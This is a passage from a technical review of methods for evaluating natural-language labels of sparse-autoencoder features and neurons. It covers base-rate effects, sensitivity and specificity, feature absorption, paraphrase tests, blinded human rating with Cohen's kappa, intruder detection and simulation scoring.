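Balanced tests, with equal numbers of active and inactive windows, can make a label look far better than it would in ordinary text. In the same corpus, the feature is active in 1 of every 10,000 windows. If a scorer using the label accepts 90% of active windows and 5% of inactive ones, then on a test with 100 windows of each type it accepts 90 active windows and 5 inactive ones, so about 95% of the accepted windows are active. Over the whole corpus, it accepts 90 active windows and 49,995 inactive ones, so only 0.18% are active.

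If a share π of all windows is active, and the scorer accepts a share t of the active windows and a share f of the silent ones, then

P(active | accepted) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The two calculations differ only in π, which drops from 0.5 to 0.0001. The 90% doesn't depend on π, so it also applies to natural text as long as the active windows in the test are representative. If we treat the scorer's acceptance as the presence of the concept, the 90% estimates specificity and the 0.18% estimates sensitivity. The 95% from the balanced test doesn't estimate either one.

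The 0.18% may still understate the label's quality. If the concept really does occur in 5% of silent windows, the label is much too broad, but if the scorer accepted that 5% by mistake, the label could be perfect. Reading a few dozen of the silent windows that the scorer accepted is usually enough to tell which is the case.

It takes many random negatives to show that the false-positive rate f is low enough. For half of the accepted windows to be active, f must be about 9 in 100,000. If a scorer rejects all 100 silent windows in a test, f could still be as high as 3%, because when an event fails to occur in n trials, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n (at 95% confidence). If f were 3%, only 0.3% of accepted windows in natural text would be active. Lowering the upper limit to 9 in 100,000 would require the scorer to reject about 33,000 silent windows without accepting one.

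Balanced tests can also rank labels in the wrong order. Suppose that, given a narrower label, the scorer accepts only 70% of active windows but also only 0.1% of silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85, against 0.925 for the label above. In natural text, however, 6.5% of the windows it accepts are active, which is 36 times the share for the broader label. The narrow label is therefore better for predicting the feature across a corpus, though the broad one may be preferable for recognising the concept among a few likely texts.

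### Grading the active texts

Measuring specificity requires judging whether each activating text contains the concept, and many texts are borderline. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade texts on a four-point scale. A text scored 0 if the concept was irrelevant throughout, 1 if the concept was only vaguely related to the text or was related but not near the highlighted token, 2 if it was loosely related to the highlighted token or related to the words around it, and 3 if it cleanly identified what had activated the feature. For a feature labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge", a passage about San Francisco's weather might score 1 and a passage about another bridge 2.

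To get P(concept | active) from such grades, the tester has to choose a cut-off, because an average grade isn't a probability. Counting only 3s can give a much lower figure than also accepting 2s, so it is better to report the number of texts at each grade. Templeton and colleagues graded only four features with straightforward meanings, so their results show how the grading works on easy cases but are little evidence about SAE features in general.

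*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025), a framework for evaluating labels, uses a similar three-point scale: absent, partially expressed and clearly expressed. It discards the middle category, so every remaining text either has the concept or lacks it. This makes the calculation cleaner but removes a lot of evidence. In the paper's comparison of grading models, GPT-4o rated 24,766 cases as partial and 19,716 as clear, so discarding the partial cases would remove more than half of those in which it found any trace of the concept. These borderline texts are also likely to reveal a label that is too broad or too narrow.

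The choice of grader matters, again because of the base rate. GPT-4o mini, which Puri and colleagues used for most of their experiments, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the cases that GPT-4o had rated as absent and 79% of those it had rated as clear. Because there were 243,233 absent cases, the two models disagreed on about 16,000 of them, slightly more than the 15,600 clear cases on which they agreed. GPT-4o mini presumably rated many of the 16,000 as partial, which would do no harm. But if it rated even a quarter of them as clear, one in five of the texts counted as containing the concept would be a mistake.

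For some concepts, a program can replace the grader. Bricken and colleagues did this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a string s is in text of the relevant type with how probable it is in the corpus as a whole:

log [ P(s | concept) / P(s) ]

A high value means that the string is typical of the concept. For Arabic script, the characters alone are almost enough to tell whether a token fits the concept, so the program can classify every token in a corpus, rather than just a sample, and fill in all four cells of the table.

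In the 2023 figures for the Arabic feature, Arabic makes up 0.13% of all tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The odds that a token is Arabic are therefore about 1 to 770 overall and about 4.3 to 1 among tokens that activate the feature. Dividing the second by the first shows that the feature is roughly 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic token.

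That still isn't the sensitivity, which also depends on how often the feature fires:

P(active | concept) = P(concept | active) · P(active) / P(concept)

If the feature fired on a hypothetical 0.10% of tokens, its sensitivity would be 0.81 × 0.10 / 0.13, or 62%. If it fired on a hypothetical 0.05%, its sensitivity would be 31%, but its specificity and its likelihood ratio of 3,300 would be almost unchanged. A feature can therefore have a very high likelihood ratio and still miss most examples of its concept.

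Such proxies work best for concepts with a recognisable form, like a script or a file format. A program that searches for "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, would miss a passage that describes the bridge without naming it, and the tester would wrongly count the feature's response to that passage as an error.

### Starting from the concept

Huang and colleagues tested their 300 neuron labels in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence containing each one, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on the listed text. In a manual check, more than 95% of these sentences were valid. Second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. For labels about spelling, they used a program instead of GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters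 inside a token.

These tests produced the success rates of 64% and 50% mentioned earlier. In one failure, a neuron labelled "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" fired on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist". F1, the harmonic mean of the two success rates, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels did contain information. But among these 300, all of which had scored at least 0.8 on the measure of Bills and colleagues, the correlation between that earlier score and F1 was −0.1. This is partly due to the narrow range of scores in the sample, but the earlier score still did not help identify the better labels within the top group.

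Testing neurons on strings that fit their label catches errors that random texts rarely expose, but the generator's output then determines which examples count as typical. Each of the 20 strings has equal weight, however common it is in real text, so the 64% success rate does not measure how often the neurons would fire on natural occurrences.

In computer vision, Kopf and colleagues apply the same idea with generated images. They use a text-to-image model to generate pictures of what the label describes, such as 50 pictures of a coffee mug, and compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image does. The other is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on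 the control images.

One test of the method used neurons in the final layer of four image classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class, so the correct label is known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had one between 0.44 and 0.49. A second test used the second-to-last layers of six models, where the correct labels are unknown. Labels from the methods INVERT and CLIP-Dissect mostly scored above 0.8, while MILAN's labels scored between 0.44 and 0.65. The measure favours INVERT, which chooses its labels by maximising an AUC.

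MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". A text-to-image model struggles to draw these, so a low score may be due to the generator as much as the label. The method also reveals little about specificity. Suppose a neuron responds to coffee mugs and to ten unrelated classes out of ImageNet's thousand. Those ten classes make up 1% of a balanced control set, so they can lower the AUC by only about 0.01.

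### When the feature is at fault

If a text written from the label fails to activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. A neuron is part of the model, so the mismatch can only count against the label. An SAE feature is itself an approximation that may have come out badly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove the ambiguity by leaving the label out:

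1. Collect 15 texts that activate the feature, ten with the highest activations and five drawn with a preference for strong ones. Each keeps ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. Show these to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share what the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the original model and the SAE on ten of the new texts.
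4. Record the share of the ten on which the feature fires.

Having a language model write new texts from a feature's activating examples, without a label, estimates how sensitive the feature would be if it had a perfect label. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such labels were sometimes too general. Comparing texts written from the examples with texts written from the label can therefore distinguish a poor label from an insensitive feature. If only the texts written from the examples activate the feature, the label needs rewriting. If neither set does, a better label may not help.

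Tian and colleagues ran their main test on an SAE with a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they evaluated, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test. Among these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. The correlation between the interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

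It is debatable whether 82 out of 1,347, or 6%, counts as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. A feature with a true firing rate of 80% on similar texts has a 3.3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so if all 1,347 were like that, about 44 would score that low. The 23 features that fired on at most two of the ten texts are much stronger evidence, since chance would probably produce none of those.

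The generated texts may also be bad examples. To check this, human annotators rated new texts against a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. But the annotators included at least one of the paper's authors, and they could have overlooked a detail that the feature depends on. Another problem is that in about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one meant to activate the feature, and these texts failed more often. Eight interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and the short context may explain three of them.

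Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity on average. It fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, and smaller SAEs of seven different designs showed the same trend. At a given width, SAEs with more features active per token had higher sensitivity. Both trends persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often features fire.

Tian and colleagues computed these averages after dropping any feature that had fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, or that fired on less than 90% of its own shortened examples. These rules removed 51% of the features at the smallest SAE width and 79% at the largest. The second rule is reasonable when examples are shortened, because a feature that needs a long context would otherwise look insensitive. But as a result, the averages describe the more common and simpler features.

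### Paraphrase

A stricter version of the test rewrites a text on which the feature fires, keeps its meaning, and checks whether the feature fires again. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a September 2026 study of TopK SAEs, defines the sensitivity of feature i as

Sᵢ = average, over texts x on which i is active, of P(i is active on a paraphrase of x)

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In one pair, a sentence saying that the group BIGBANG "transcends language" becomes one saying that it "surpasses language barriers". A feature for the word "transcends" should activate on the first sentence but not the second, yet a paraphrase test would count this as a failure. Testers should therefore leave out labels that describe a word or a spelling rather than a meaning.

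In SAEs trained on GPT-2, the sensitivity of rare features was 0.650 with 3,072 features, of which 32 could be active at once, and 0.585 with 12,288 features and up to 128 active. Common features stayed above 0.95. Since both the width and the number k of allowed features had changed, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k:

| Factor varied | Low | Middle | High |
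|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed active features k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Each number is the mean sensitivity of rare features over the settings of the other factor. Raising k lowers sensitivity by 15 points, while width has little effect. Of the active features closest to the selection cut-off, 94% were no longer active after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

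This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider and rises as more features are active at once. The difference may come from the texts each test starts from. Tian and colleagues start from strong activations, which are well above the cut-off. The paraphrase test starts from any text on which the feature is active, however weakly, and a larger k lets in more features that barely qualify. Both findings could then be true of the same SAE, because a larger k could make strong activations more reliable while adding weak ones that appear and disappear between paraphrases. Running both tests on one set of SAEs would settle the question.

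The paraphrase figures are also of limited use for validating labels. The researchers averaged the model's activations over all tokens of a text, up to 64 of them, and gave the SAE this average. A feature can be active on the average without being active on any single token, or active on some tokens but not on the average. "Rare" here means active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, which is far more often than most of the SAE features discussed so far. The scores also depend heavily on the texts. The same SAEs scored 0.585 on one collection of paraphrases and 0.467 on a larger one, so the comparison between settings is more trustworthy than any single score.

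### Feature absorption

Some misses result from how SAEs learn. Chanin and colleagues looked for features that recognise a word's first letter, which is always known. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on nearly every S-word they tested, but not on "short". Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The SAE's training objective rewards this arrangement. Suppose that the model represents "short" as the sum of a direction u for "starts with S" and a direction v for the word's other properties. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct it:

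x = 1·u + 1·v

But the SAE can also build the letter into the word's own feature, by giving that feature the direction w = u + v. Now a single feature is enough:

x = 1·w

Using half as many active features lowers the penalty on activity without making the reconstruction worse. The "starts with S" feature can then stay inactive on "short", because the other feature has absorbed its contribution to the reconstruction. This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S" or algebra implies mathematics. In a small artificial dataset with four known concepts, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

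They then checked whether the language model uses the absorbed information. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same two conditions, so absorption is a plausible cause of the decline, though neither group measured how much of the decline it explains. The published absorption rates are probably too low, because a miss counts as absorption only if the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. This excludes cases where several features together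 take its place.

Random texts about a concept seldom reveal absorption if only a small share of the concept's cases are absorbed. A tester should instead collect the misses, the texts about the concept on which the feature fails to fire, and check which other features fire on them. If the misses cluster on a few words or subtopics, each with a strong feature of its own, a label such as "starts with S" is roughly right but needs a list of exceptions. If they are scattered, the label is more likely to be wrong, or the feature is unreliable.

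### What FADE separates

Puri and colleagues combine tests that start from the concept with tests that start from the feature, so that researchers can identify the fault from the pattern of scores.

| Score | What the tester compares | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on texts written from the label and on random natural texts | The label is too imprecise to produce texts that activate the feature |
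| Responsiveness | Activations on natural texts with and without the concept | The feature does not respond more strongly to the concept |
| Purity | How often the concept is present among the strongest activations, at every possible cut-off | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | The model's output with the feature raised, lowered or switched off | The feature does not bring the concept into the output |

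Clarity is closest to sensitivity and purity to specificity. Responsiveness lies between the two. (Faithfulness is a steering test and concerns the effect claim.)

Clarity and responsiveness both use |2·AUC − 1|, which runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. Ties are common with SAE features because most activations are exactly zero. The formula in the paper counts a tie as 0, so a feature that never fires would have an AUC of 0 and a clarity of 1. Counting each tie as half a win gives that feature a clarity of 0 instead. It also makes clarity easier to interpret. If the feature fires on a share s of the texts written from the label and on none of the random ones, the AUC is s + (1 − s)/2, and the clarity is exactly s, the sensitivity on generated texts.

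Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but is labeled just "belt". Texts written from the label are about clothing and don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate it do contain the word "belt". Another feature's label correctly names its main concept, and only its low purity shows that it also responds to several other things.

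The low-clarity pattern is common among SAE features. Neurons in Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.67 for clarity and 0.61 for purity, while features in a 16,000-feature SAE, labeled by the same procedure, averaged 0.57 for clarity and 0.69 for purity. With 65,000 features, clarity fell to 0.46 and purity only to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes an exact label harder to write.

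Less sensitive features would also lower clarity. But Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity above 0.9 for SAEs of the same width on the same model when they wrote texts from examples instead of labels. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different layers and Tian and colleagues had already excluded half of the features. Still, the gap between 0.46 and 0.92 is so wide that imprecise labels probably account for a good part of it.

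## Having people rate labels without knowing what they are rating

Every measure so far depends on judging whether a text contains the labelled concept, and in most studies a language model does this. Human ratings take longer to collect, but they are the usual check on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a model's judgments only to the extent that they correlate with people's. Human ratings also show whether people can apply the label, which matters because people will read it.

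Human raters' expectations can bias their ratings, and the remedy is to hide anything that could create those expectations. Someone who has spent a year training SAEs will probably look harder for a pattern in an SAE feature than in a neuron, and researchers in this field often rate their own work. Bricken and colleagues' rater was one of the paper's authors, and Paulo and Belrose also did their own rating.

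| What to hide | What can go wrong if raters know it |
|---|---|
| Whether the unit is a neuron, an SAE feature or a random direction | They look harder for a pattern where they expect one |
| Which method wrote the label | They favour their own method, or the newer one |
| The activation bin of each text | They assume that weak activations fit badly, and so produce the decline they are supposed to measure |
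| Whether a text activates the feature | They accept the label for every activating text by default |
| The automatic score and the other raters' answers | Their agreement is no longer independent evidence |

Raters can sometimes guess what they are rating even when the names are hidden. Neurons fire often, so a text with half its tokens marked probably comes from a neuron. A label can also reveal which method produced it, for example if one method begins every label with "this feature activates on". A tester can remove stock phrases like this and show the same number of marked tokens for every unit, but rewording the rest of the label would change what is being tested.

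### A rating procedure

Most published human ratings measure how interpretable a feature is. The rater looks at the examples, thinks of an explanation and rates how well it works. Testing an existing label is a different task, because the rater needs to see the label and apply it to texts that played no part in writing it. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Draw the features at random from each layer and collect their labels from every method in the comparison.
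2. For each label, draw about 20 texts: ten activating texts spread over the activation quantiles, five random texts on which the feature is silent, and five hard negatives.
3. Mark one token in each text, including the silent ones, so that the marking doesn't reveal the answer.
4. Add control items, such as shuffled labels, and a few repeated items to check whether raters agree with themselves.
5. Write a rubric that ties each grade to something visible in the text, and try it on practice items that don't count.
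6. Mix the features together, using a different order for each rater.
7. Have at least two people rate every item without discussing it, and calculate their agreement before they settle any differences.

Twenty texts are enough to detect a bad label but not to rank two good ones, because a rater's accuracy on one label has a standard error of about nine percentage points if the true value is 80%. Questions about different features need to be mixed because, as Paulo and Belrose point out, a person carries information over from earlier questions, whereas a language model starts each one afresh. They therefore chose the feature for each question at random to avoid long runs of the same one.

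Rubrics need as much care as the sampling. Templeton and colleagues' four grades work well for single texts because each describes how the concept relates to the marked token. But a rubric can describe every grade and still confuse people. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model judge whether a feature's effect on the output has a sensible connection to the texts that activate it. Their five-point rubric gives a 1 to a connection with no support and a 2 to one that the evidence contradicts. Many people would reverse these grades, so two raters with the same view of a feature could grade it differently. This doesn't affect which features pass, since passing requires a 4.

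### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 40 labels fits its feature:

| | B: fits | B: doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fits | 37 | 1 | 38 |
| A: doesn't fit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 1 | 40 |

They agree on 37 of 40 labels, or 92.5%. But A accepts 95% of the labels and B accepts 97.5%, so they would agree often even if they answered at these rates without reading anything:

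pₑ = 0.95 × 0.975 + 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.9275

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement pₒ with this chance agreement pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.925 − 0.9275) / (1 − 0.9275) = −0.03

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so these raters agree no more often than they would by chance. They never reject the same label. Nearly all the labels may be good, or both raters may accept almost anything, and we can't tell which from these 40 items.

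Shuffled labels can show whether raters are accepting everything. If two raters both reject 37 of 40 shuffled labels and split on the other three, they aren't. Suppose they also judge 40 real labels, and each rater accepts half of the 80 items overall. Kappa is then 0.85 for the whole set but still −0.03 for the real labels. A report should give the two figures separately, because otherwise a tester could raise kappa just by adding shuffled labels that are easy to reject.

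Liu and colleagues' human study has the same raw agreement as the invented example but a much higher kappa. Their system is an AI agent that describes what activates an SAE feature, what raising the feature does to the output, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 features on a five-point scale, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the connection was plausible enough to pass, and kappa was 0.826. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 57%, which we would expect if each rater gave the more common verdict on roughly seven features in ten. Liu and colleagues had chosen features with low, middle and high scores, so the raters had a mix of good and bad cases to judge. Because of this selection, the share of good descriptions in the sample doesn't estimate the share among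 all features.

The same two experts agreed less when they had to classify the connection as equivalent (the same concept at both ends), a shift (different but related concepts) or a break (no clear relation). They gave the same answer for 28 of 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576. This matters because a model made the same kind of classification to produce one of the main findings, that 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions at both ends are not equivalent. Some of the experts' 12 disagreements may have been between "shift" and "break", which wouldn't change the 70.7%.

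Plain kappa is too strict for grades on a scale because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as being as bad as one between 1 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues report 0.841 on this measure. Correlation can't replace it, since two raters' grades can correlate perfectly even if one rater always grades one point lower than the other.

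### Blinded ratings of neurons and SAE features

The 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues was an early blinded comparison of SAE features with neurons. The rater formed an interpretation from texts across the whole activation range and from the tokens that the feature makes more likely as the next token, then scored it:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit of the strongly activating tokens | 0–5 |
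| Fit of the tokens that the feature makes more likely | 0–3 |
| If some of these don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

Across the 412 activation intervals in the sample, the median score for SAE features was 12 out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, though they call this threshold very subjective.

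A gap of 12 points is hard to attribute to a rater's mild preference, even if he could sometimes recognise a neuron from its examples. But with only one rater, there is no way to measure agreement. The total score is also less useful for checking a label than the separate items, because a feature can score 11 when none of the tokens it makes more likely fit the interpretation, and three of those points would come from the rater's own confidence.

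Later studies compared types of SAE with one another, where the differences are much smaller. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested a design that uses separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order without knowing the type of SAE or the layer. For each feature, the rater wrote an explanation if they could find one and marked the feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable.

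Rajamanoharan and colleagues pair each gated feature with a baseline feature that the same person rated from the same part of the same model, so a strict rater or a difficult layer affects both features equally. With "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). They reasonably conclude that gated features are at least comparable to the baseline. The advantage was 0.40 for SAEs on the outputs of MLP layers, the layers that contain the neurons, and close to zero in the other two places they tested. The MLP result (p = 0.003) would remain significant after a correction for three comparisons.

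This design is good for comparing methods, but it has two weaknesses as a check on labels. Raters were asked to explain the highest activating examples in particular, and only one person rated each feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found some evidence that raters judged differently, but without a second rating of the same feature they couldn't measure how much. There was also a small lapse in the blinding, because a debugging problem led people to rate the Gemma attention SAEs separately, so they knew where those features came from. They still didn't know which SAEs were gated, so the main comparison should be unaffected.

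In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people rated features from 81 SAEs of three types, using examples from the whole activation range. The three types received similar ratings. A result like this is convincing only if the raters would have noticed a real difference. One way to check is to include neurons or random directions in the same batch.

Relaxing the procedure has drawbacks, as other studies show. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors inspected 30 features from each SAE together, so their judgments can't be used to measure agreement. They acknowledge that the method depends heavily on subjective judgment and that they may have missed the more abstract features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated interpretability from 0 to 100. Random SAE features averaged 52.8, while features from two circuits (groups of features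 that work together on a task) averaged 62.3 and 81.5. The crowdworkers also rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons. Crowdworkers have no stake in the result, but the paper notes that the choice of annotators influenced the scores and that ratings from a truly random sample of people would probably vary more.

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

If raters reject a label, the label may be wrong, or the feature may have no describable pattern. Paulo and Belrose separate these possibilities by removing the label. They adapt a 2009 test for topic models, in which people pick the word that doesn't belong in a list. In their version, called intruder detection, the rater sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four excerpts from the same activation decile activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The activating tokens are marked in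 the four, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The rater has to pick the intruder, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Every question has a correct answer, which a plausibility rating lacks, so raters do not score higher by imagining a pattern in unrelated texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes did.

Paulo and Belrose tried this on 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. In an earlier version, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the average was 65% on 56 features, so nearly doubling the sample hardly changed the result. On a separate set of 40 features, two human raters' scores had a correlation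 of 0.87, though each feature had only three to five questions.

The scores for individual features are less certain because people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature. With ten questions, people have a 12% chance of getting four or more right even if the feature's examples have nothing in common.

Together with a score for the label, the intruder score suggests what to do next:

| Intruder score | Label's score | Likely explanation |
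|---|---|---|
| High | High | The examples belong together and the label captures what they share |
| High | Low | The label is badly worded or covers only part of the pattern |
| Low | Low | The examples share nothing that raters can see, so a new label probably won't help |
| Low | High | The label test may be too easy, or the pattern may be too subtle to see in four texts |

Paulo and colleagues' food feature, described earlier, would probably belong in the second row. Its vague label scored badly, but the label "food" succeeded, which shows that the examples had something in common. A low intruder score is less conclusive, because a feature may depend on more context than the 32 tokens shown.

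A high intruder score doesn't prove that a feature has only one meaning. Suppose a feature fires equally often on Korean text and on academic citations. If four activating texts are chosen at random, there is a one-in-eight chance that all have the same meaning and a three-in-eight chance of two of each. In both cases the intruder is the only text without a partner, so the rater can find it. The other half of the time, the split is three to one, so two texts look out of place and the rater has to guess between them. Expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%, well above the average for real features. If one meaning always activates the feature more strongly, the two meanings will mostly fall in different deciles, and accuracy could approach 100%. The right label for this feature would be "Korean text or academic citations", and a label that mentions only one of them would fall in the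 second row of the table.

Paulo and Belrose also tried taking the intruder from a different decile of the same feature. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, this intruder would be impossible to spot. When the four other texts came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. With the deciles reversed, it succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that weak examples are so varied that the strong one looks like the most typical of the five. Whatever the reason, most of these features don't have a single meaning that is either present or absent.

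The results of intruder detection agree better with fuzzing than with detection:

| Features from | Who looked for the intruder | Features | Correlation with fuzzing | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | People | 105 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| SmolLM2 135M | Language model | 105 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Language model | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 160M | Language model | 230 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

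The Pythia features come from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. The marked tokens are a likely reason for the difference, since they appear in intruder detection and fuzzing but not in detection. When a feature has a high intruder score, a low detection score is therefore weaker evidence against its label than a low fuzzing score would be.

Paulo and Belrose's other label-free task, example embedding, needs neither a person nor a large model. It uses a small embedding model to check whether a new activating text q is closer to other activating texts than to silent ones:

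Δ = (mean similarity of q to activating texts) − (mean similarity of q to silent texts)

It does the reverse for a new silent text and combines the results into an AUROC. In the 2025 version, the score's correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48, and Paulo and Belrose suspected that the embedding model didn't process the marks around the active tokens correctly. In the 2026 version, they used a larger embedding model trained on similar tasks, and the correlation rose to 0.78. They trained it on features that already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which may account for some of the new score's 0.87 correlation with fuzzing.

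### Cost, sample size and plausibility

Human rating is too slow to cover a whole SAE. If judging one label takes three minutes, two people rating all the labels in an SAE with 16,000 features would need 1,600 hours in total, so human studies use samples, usually small ones. If raters approve 30 of 40 randomly chosen labels, the true share could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. A sample like this is enough to describe the general quality of a set of labels, or to check a model that will score the rest, but not to judge a particular label outside the sample.

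A larger sample wouldn't help if the raters were asked the wrong question. Liu and colleagues' raters judged how well the descriptions fitted and how plausible the connection was, which doesn't require predicting how the feature responds to a new text. Two careful raters who saw only activating texts for the "don't stop" feature would probably both accept the label "the word 'stop'", even though it is wrong. Adding hard negatives turns the rating into a test of prediction, as long as the raters don't know which texts activate the feature.

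## Scoring a label by how well a model predicts activations from it

People can rate a few dozen labels, but an SAE can have millions of features. Most published scores therefore come from a language model, the scorer, that uses a label to predict how the feature behaves on new texts. The methods differ in what the scorer predicts, which largely determines which wrong labels they can catch. In simulation it predicts an activation value for every token, in detection whether a whole text activates the feature, and in fuzzing whether a few marked tokens fit the label.

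### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 to score GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 also making the predictions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to SAE features in these steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, run the model on them and record the feature's activation at every token.
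2. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to the explainer, with the number for each token.
4. Ask the explainer what makes the feature fire. Its answer is the label.
5. Give the label to a second model, the simulator, along with five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The simulator predicts a number for each token.
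6. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations over all 640 tokens.

For each token, the simulator gives every number from 0 to 10 a probability, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 0 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the prediction is 2. The tester therefore needs access to the simulator's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's public interface returned probabilities for it but not for GPT-4.

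If aₜ is the true activation at token t, sₜ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their means, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)² ]

with each sum running over every token of every text. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, confirms that OpenAI's code pools the tokens in this way. Pooling gives the simulator credit for distinguishing a text with strong activations from a silent one, even if it then picks the wrong tokens within the text. The scale of the predictions makes no difference. Doubling every simulated value, or adding 3 to each, leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the size.

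Researchers still use this score. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, ranks labels for polysemantic neurons by the same correlation on held-out texts.

Most scores are low. OpenAI found labels scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and said that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly. In Chen's sample of 400 of these neurons, the mean score was 0.160. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions account for after the best rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.16 to less than 3%. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one SAE as an unselected sample. Among these, a label about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one about surnames and other parts of names scored 0.33, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

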